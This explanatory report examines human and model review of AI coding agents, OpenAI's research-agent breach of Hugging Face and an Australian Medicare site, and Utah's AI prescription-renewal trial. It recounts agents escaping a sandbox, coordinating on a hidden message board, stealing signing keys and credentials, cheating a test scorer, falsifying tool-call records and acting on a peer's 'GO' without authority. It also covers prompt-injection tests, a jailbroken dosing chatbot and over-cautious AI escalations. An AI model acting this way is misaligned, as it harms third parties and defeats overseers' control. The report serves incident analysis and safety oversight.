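Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

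### How often the second model is wrong

A reviewer can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one, and making it stricter usually trades fewer errors of one kind for more of the other. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages for this reason. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower second stage reasons about the same action and can overrule it. The companies have published these error rates:

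| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | not reported |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Codex Auto-review, artificial cases of exceeding a request | 9.7% | about 0.9% |

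The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to a case like PocketOS because it comes from real actions that went beyond what a user had asked, which Anthropic calls overeager. It is also the least precise figure, since it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

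OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved and Auto-review refused. Some users may have approved harmful requests, so a few of these refusals could have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues say that red-teaming, in which people and models deliberately attack a system, found cases where Auto-review approved commands it should have stopped. They do not regard Auto-review as a guarantee of security. OpenAI also tested Auto-review retrospectively on the breach by its own research agents.

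Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations, risky actions got through in 81% of cases. That rate would be misleading for ordinary work, but the contrast between the two tests fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier struggles more with unclear consent than with obvious danger.

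Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against each model it tested. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even without safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded under full access and 5.83% under Auto-review. Auto-review's second model therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

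### 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that need review, and 10 of them are harmful. If the reviewer allows a share m of harmful actions and blocks a share f of harmless ones, the expected numbers are:

harmful actions blocked = 10 × (1 − m)

harmless actions blocked = 990 × f

For the full Claude Code classifier, m (the share of harmful actions allowed) is 0.17 and f (the share of harmless actions blocked) is 0.004. The first stage alone allowed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The Codex row uses OpenAI's figures of 9.7% for m and 0.9% for f.

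| Reviewer | Harmful allowed | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 0.7 | 9.3 | 84 | 10% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4 | 68% |
| Codex Auto-review | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9 | 50% |

If the first stage sent every block to a developer, the developer would get about 93 alerts, nine in ten of them false, and would soon learn to approve them, as people do with permission prompts. With both stages, the developer would get about 12 alerts, two thirds of them real, but one more harmful action would get through.

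Harmful actions are probably much rarer than one in a hundred in most people's work. If one in 1,000 actions were harmful, the two stages together would still block about four harmless actions per 1,000, but on average less than one harmful action. Only 17% of the alerts would be for harmful actions, even though the classifier would be as accurate as before.

The developer wouldn't have to answer most of these alerts. If the 12 blocks came in one session and no three came in a row, auto mode would send 12 notifications without pausing for approval. The one or two harmful actions that got through would produce no alert, so a session without alerts could still include a harmful action.

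A developer who answered all 1,000 prompts as inattentively as Anthropic's testers did would stop only one or two of the ten harmful actions, while one who carefully read every command might stop nearly all of them.

### Which actions a person should approve

Approving every action makes sense if the reviewer stays attentive through hundreds of prompts. A developer knows things that are not in the conversation, such as that a database named "test" holds real customers' data. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who already reviews every action carefully. But the tester study suggests that few people can do this for a whole session. Approving every action also requires the developer to be at the computer, so an agent working overnight would stop at the first prompt and wait until morning.

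An agent can be designed to ask only before irreversible actions, on the assumption that people have limited attention and will use it well on a few important questions. Claude Code's prompt for deleting the home directory works this way, and users can add ask rules for other commands. However, it is hard to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible. At Railway, whether the same deletion could be undone depended on where the request came from. Sending a confidential file to a stranger is also irreversible, even though the original remains in place.

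Software can make more actions reversible. In the *Shall We Approve?* (2026) experiments, the system rolls back a blocked command and tells the coding agent why. As a result, fewer decisions need a person, but a rollback cannot recover data that has already left the computer.

Letting a model screen requests first relies on people responding properly to a few unexpected alerts after long periods with none. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. A developer interrupted after several hours may no longer know what the agent was doing, and neither company has published a test of how well people judge the remaining alerts. The tester study measured a different task, because its participants saw every prompt.

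For ordinary coding, the evidence favours running the agent in a sandbox and having a model review its requests to go beyond it. Most people don't read prompts carefully enough for manual approval to be safer, and many turn the prompts off. The risk is greater with a live database or a company's cloud accounts, where one of the 17% of overeager actions that the reviewing model misses could cause permanent damage. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who gets three such requests a week is more likely to read them than one who has already approved fifty commands that day.

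## OpenAI's research agents and the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing them to. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were supposed to stay in a sandbox without internet access. Unlike the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use, they had no second model reviewing risky requests, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do without the usual safeguards.

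Most of the public record comes from a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on 26 August. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators mainly examined 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report, so no outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of its own alerts and response.

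### The intended limits and the shared credential

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. OpenAI set the network limits separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read the web through a centrally controlled cache. Most agents had no permitted way to contact agents on other tasks.

Agents often needed to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want containers contacting public download sites directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, and let the agents download from that. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, so it connected the isolated agents to the internet and to each other.

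Many of the runs shared one Artifactory credential by design. OpenAI's timeline calls it a reader credential, but agents used it to leave files for one another without exploiting a flaw. An agent that only installs packages does not need to write anything that other agents can see. A credential limited to downloads would have made the first message board harder to build.

### Warnings from May to July

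On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get outside through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply.

By 26 May, agents had got past the network boundary and reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this information.

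On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created their own accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One possible explanation is that a cybersecurity test is meant to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so an alert during one may seem to show that the test is working. But the scanning targeted OpenAI's own network, which was not part of the test.

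The agents kept their administrator access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic made Artifactory unavailable. On 5 July, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and altered settings. They took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July, they had rebuilt Artifactory, blocked the route to administrator access, removed the shared credential from new runs and reported the flaw to JFrog.

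Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in Artifactory, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

Revocation on 5 July worked for the access that responders knew about. But the new board did not require a login, so responders had no credential to revoke. On 9 July the rebuilt Artifactory issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. The rebuild had erased the old messages but did not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while the first board and the unintended internet access existed, and the training had rewarded some attempts to get around restrictions.

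OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. An internal team had seen it in May, and the June responders had described it, but those leaders evidently had neither finding. OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether these signals required action. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

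### The breach

On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and by 05:04 the board contained working credentials for the company's production systems. Later that day, agents began running their own commands on those systems. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

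In total, agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because it might detect the cheating.

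Some agents recognised that they had no authority to do this. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and that its task did not cover Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face either, so it could not authorise the first. In Maria's purchase, the payment server would have checked a token for this authority, but here the only check was the first agent's judgement about a message from a peer. Other agents refused to take part, and some disrupted the transfer of private data.

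### One credential, many agents

Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability. Agents that share a credential become one principal, so an entry in Artifactory's log can show that some run made a request, but not which run, model or task it came from. An investigator has to work that out from other evidence, such as times and network addresses.

The June responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. But the evaluations that began in July included tens of thousands of agents, so responders who knew which evaluation was involved would still face a long search for the agents responsible. If 1,000 runs share a credential, revoking it to stop one agent interrupts all 1,000, which gives responders a reason to wait. Giving each run its own credential lets them stop one run without interrupting the others.

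Attribution was even harder between companies. The agents entered Hugging Face with its users' stolen credentials and relayed some traffic through an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned of its role when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

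The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors used a separate record.

### A stolen signing key

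On 13 July, agents regained control of Artifactory and stole the private key it used to sign administrator tokens. They used the key to forge a token, which Artifactory accepted.

A service that checks signatures and keeps a list of revoked tokens applies roughly this rule to each token t:

accept(t) = valid signature(t, K) and not expired(t) and id(t) ∉ R

K is the signing key and R is the list of revoked identifiers. Revoking a token adds its identifier to R. But anyone who has the private key can write another token with a new identifier, a later expiry date and administrator rights, and it will pass all three checks. Revoking forged tokens therefore doesn't end the forger's access.

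On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The key still worked six days after the theft, and the agents used it to regain administrator access. Because they could issue themselves a new credential at any time, they didn't need to keep a hidden program running in Artifactory.

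To end this kind of access, a company has to replace K and make its services reject everything signed with the old key. Every legitimate user then needs a new token, which can interrupt ordinary work. The company also has to know that someone has stolen the key, which OpenAI did not know on 13 July. A safer design keeps the key in a separate device or service that signs tokens on request but never releases it. An intruder could still request signatures while inside, but could not take the key and use it later.

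Even a new key does not remove accounts that an intruder has created. An administrator can add users with their own passwords or tokens, and the service treats those users as legitimate. OpenAI's responders therefore also had to find and delete the agents' accounts.

### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI discovered the July activity when its monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory roles. OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to follow what the agents did while staff investigated:

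| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that runs Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Responders delete that account |

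Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but an agent that could switch off a sensor might have prevented the next alert.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied research workloads all outbound network access, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. They withdrew much more access than on 5 July, when they had repaired Artifactory and let the evaluations resume.

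OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models by 23 July and locked down their weights, the files that contain the trained models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Revoking a model therefore requires a complete inventory of its versions.

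### Changes made and changes planned

OpenAI's report lists its reforms under the repeated heading "Changes made", but describes several of them as work in progress. Together with the summary, it gives this picture as of 26 August:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring models' written reasoning in tool-using training and evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
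| Paging staff about the most severe alerts at any hour | In place |
| Pausing activity if staff cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Expected of staff |
| Restricting outbound connections across research systems | Under way |
| A tool to find and stop evaluations anywhere in the company | In development |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page | In development |
| A list of behaviours that require escalation, graded by severity | In development |
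| Defined rights to pause a run, isolate systems and approve a restart | Planned |

The last measure addresses the failure of 27 June most directly. On-call staff gave advice that day, but OpenAI does not say who had the authority to stop the run, whether that person heard of the alert, or who approved the restart on 7 July. The planned protocol would specify which teams must take part in a response and who makes these decisions.

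The authority to approve a restart may be more important than the authority to stop agents. Responders interrupted the agents on 5 July, but the breach happened because evaluations resumed two days later, before the people in charge understood how the agents had been communicating. Someone with authority over restarts could have first asked for an explanation of the May and June observations.

OpenAI had already paused a model in other circumstances, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It suspended internal access to the model, which was trained for long tasks, after noticing failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring.

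### Thirty minutes to decide

According to its report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the paged teams then have up to another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The process could therefore take an hour even if everyone meets the target.

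In the second period, the new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring staff to have evidence that the alert was wrong before they let a run continue. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. When the responders gave their advice on 27 June, they had already confirmed that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other systems, so they could hardly have called the alert a false positive.

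On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe and could have stopped the runs at once. OpenAI's unfinished shutdown tool is meant to make immediate stops easier.

On 11 July, though, only 29 minutes passed between the upload of the malicious file and the appearance of Hugging Face's production credentials on the board. Even if a monitor had flagged the upload and paged staff immediately, they could have followed the rule exactly and still been too late to protect those credentials. When an agent is attacking outside systems, pausing it automatically while staff investigate would be safer. It would also interrupt more harmless runs, and OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate that would show how many.

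### Testing the new monitoring with hindsight

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running at the time, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In this monitoring, models read an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

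The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their intentions. One described itself as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", which is much harder to mistake for normal test behaviour than a burst of network scanning. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to falsify their records but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Agents that disguised their reasoning would be harder for the same monitors to catch.

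During its investigation, OpenAI also improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If it then tested the improved monitor on the same incident, the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack. OpenAI does not report how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged during the same days.

A page is useful only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the page in OpenAI's retrospective test. Better monitoring might have made that alert more convincing, but staff already had enough information to investigate further and stop the run.

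OpenAI ran other tests afterwards. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs it examined. Models attacked infrastructure outside their task less than one hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. If the same ratio had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. This is only a rough illustration, since the agents influenced one another, but even such a large reduction would not be enough, because a single agent started the July message board.

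The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine training data. With that access, the experts could repeat OpenAI's monitoring test and measure the false alarms. They could also examine the instructions the agents received. OpenAI's report omits these instructions, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

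### Late notice to Australia

In June 2026, another OpenAI research agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines when the site blocked its requests, and it found a way around the blocks. It read non-public files and wrote files to the server. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

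Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct how long OpenAI took to report the breach. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs, but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had a record of it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later.

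Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable. Such an inbox is reasonable for an outside researcher reporting a flaw, but OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent and needed to reach someone who could order an investigation immediately. It had done this with Hugging Face, which it contacted the day it found the stolen credentials. The planned protocol would make notifying affected parties a defined responsibility.

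Other companies have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

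Anthropic's decision is simple to apply because nobody has to judge each action or website, but it also prevents evaluators from testing how an agent behaves on the live web. A similar suspension at OpenAI would have prevented the Medicare breach, where the agent had permission to use the internet. It would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because those agents already had no permission to go online and found a way around the restriction.

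### Ordinary security and capable agents

Many of the weaknesses in this case would be familiar to any security team. Runs shared a credential, and agents could read stored key material without logging in. Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, also includes service accounts with too many permissions. The machine that agents took over on 19 July had a publicly known flaw. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urged security specialists to keep the event in perspective, though he agreed that AI is making real advances in offensive security. In Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who runs an AI governance network, blamed the way organisations oversee AI more than the technology.

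Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people were ready to accept what the attack implied. It was the first publicly known case of an autonomous system designing and carrying out such an attack. The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes after the incident listed eight vulnerabilities. Installing updates promptly cannot fix a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. When OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents found another within two days.

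Ordinary security measures would still have made an unknown flaw less useful, because they don't depend on predicting which flaw an agent will find. If OpenAI had allowed Artifactory to connect only to a short list of package sites, an agent that took control of it could not have used it to reach the whole internet. Separate credentials would have helped responders find the agents involved, and narrower service accounts would have limited what those agents could reach next.

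But ordinary practice, as most organisations apply it, would probably not have been enough. It usually leaves some weaknesses unfixed because a human intruder has limited time and may never find them. Hundreds of agents searched OpenAI's systems at once and shared what they found, so if one agent missed a weakness, another was likely to find it. OpenAI concludes that least privilege and isolation remain vital, but that a company should not rely on any single control.

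Capable agents also leave less time to respond. A company can reasonably spend a day investigating odd traffic from a program that can do little harm. But capable agents may take over another company's systems in half that time, so staff need permission to stop a run before they fully understand what it is doing.

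## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah's first agreement on AI prescribing lets the state government end the trial at any time and for any reason, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff did not clearly have the authority to stop a run.

The trial became public in January 2026 and made Utah the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system comes from Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. Normally only licensed practitioners may authorise a renewal, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that the lines between roles in medicine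 are "kind of sacred" and that redrawing such lines is his department's core expertise.

### The role in the agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed to a Utah resident. The agreement is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The drug must be on an attached list of about 190, which includes lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression and the blood thinner apixaban. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients can renew a drug only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician in person or by video.

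Suppose Ruth has run out of lisinopril. She creates an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. Doctronic's software matches the name on the label to hers and checks Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks Ruth what she takes the drug for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case.

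The AI must escalate when a case exceeds a set complexity threshold, when the information conflicts, or when Ruth's condition suggests the drug may be causing a problem. Ruth can ask for a physician at any point. Her pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

Most of these limits depend on Doctronic's own software. The pharmacist is a more independent check but can't know whether Ruth answered the AI's questions truthfully. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that in March security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, and that the Utah system has some separate safeguards. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that an outside red-teaming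 report found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attack. The office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops block controlled substances.

### Reports, withdrawal and responsibility

Doctronic must log every decision point and send the office a monthly report. The report gives the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the two agreed. It also includes a random sample of case excerpts. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in Utah's newer trials of AI diagnosis must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

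Doctronic keeps the log and writes the reports, so the state's oversight depends on how thoroughly the state checks them. The office says it verifies the key figures.

If the state ends the agreement, Doctronic loses its legal protection and the ordinary licensing rules apply again. The office can also require extra safeguards during the trial, so it could bring back full physician review without ending the agreement. Neither step would recall a 90-day supply that a patient had already collected.

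Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, though in the later phases that physician may not have seen it before it went out. Under the agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing won't enforce several rules on professional conduct against physicians merely for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The named physician therefore faces less risk of professional discipline than the office's FAQ suggests when it presents the physician's name as a guarantee of accountability and describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched".

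Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the denial of liability and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial.

### Three phases and the count of 250

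| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

The agreement sets the threshold for physician review in patients, but other accounts give it in prescriptions. At the launch, the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The office's FAQ says the original rule was 250 prescriptions in total, but that the office has since changed it so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still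 approve each move.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people. A single total would also let 240 renewals of blood pressure drugs and ten of blood thinners move both kinds of drug to later review, which the new rule prevents.

The trial was still in phase one in August, seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October. The office would have to decide on any extension, according to the FAQ, which does not report a decision.

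### The first five months of data

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that gives:

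| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

Physicians therefore agreed with the AI on about 85 of every 100 requests.

Second physicians reviewed the cases in which the first physician had wanted more information, and sided with the AI in about two thirds of them. At least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI in 97% of its recommendations, which leaves about two renewals per 100 requests that neither would have approved. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% and calls the results "very reasonable". But the second review seems to have covered only the disagreements, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians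 had also reviewed the renewals that the first physician approved, they would probably have objected to some of them.

Some of the disagreement may reflect ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and rates the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office.

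The main weakness of the data is the sample size, which Fierce Healthcare calls small. Neither its article nor TechTarget's gives the number of requests. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic physicians judging their own company's product. They may have become less attentive after approving many sound renewals in a row, as the testers of coding agents did. By August the state had started an independent review, but it has not yet published results.

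### Too much caution

If the AI escalated Ruth's request out of excess caution, she would have to wait for a video appointment to get a drug she could safely have had within minutes. The appointment would also take up physician time, which the trial is supposed to save. Overly cautious escalations are the AI's most common disagreement with physicians, at 8.7 per 100 requests.

In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

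Tuning could also make the AI approve cases that it now rightly escalates. Suppose a new version halves the unnecessary escalations, from 8.7 to about 4.3 per 100 requests, but also approves one in 20 of the 19.3 cases that physicians agreed needed more information. About four patients would get their medicine sooner, and about one would get a renewal that should have waited. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on the drug. The rates at which physicians agreed with the earlier version would no longer describe the system, but Utah's agreement does not require the count to 250 to restart after such a change.

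### What 250 cases without a serious error could establish

Suppose physicians check 250 of the AI's recommendations and find no serious error. If each recommendation has a probability p of being seriously wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no error in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The rule of three gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. Setting the chance above to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 250 cases, 3/250 is 1.2%, or about one serious error in every 83 recommendations.

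| Cases without a serious error | Error rate the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 1 in 417 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If one in 83 renewals contained a serious error, there would be about 1,200 such errors in 100,000 renewals. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a trial of 250 cases would have a 78% chance of finding none. A trial of that size is therefore enough to expose a system that often makes serious mistakes, but it provides very little evidence about rare harms.

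The evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. A physician who sees only the information the AI gathered may miss something Ruth forgot to mention. Several prescriptions for one patient are also not independent, and with about 190 drugs on the list, 250 renewals average little more than one per drug.

The new rule helps with the last problem. The agreement's list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the medication groups follow those classes, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per group, before every group had advanced. A clean record would then rule out error rates above about one in 750 for the system as a whole, but only above about one in 83 for each group. One class includes both aspirin and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so a group could reach 250 reviews mostly through its safer drugs.

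In phase one, physicians could stop a dangerous renewal before it reached a patient, so the absence of serious incidents also does not show that the AI's recommendations were all safe. The useful figure is how many dangerous renewals the AI recommended.

### The licensing board's objections

In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The agreement included a promise to share benchmark results with the state medical board.

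Their medical objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision. A physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

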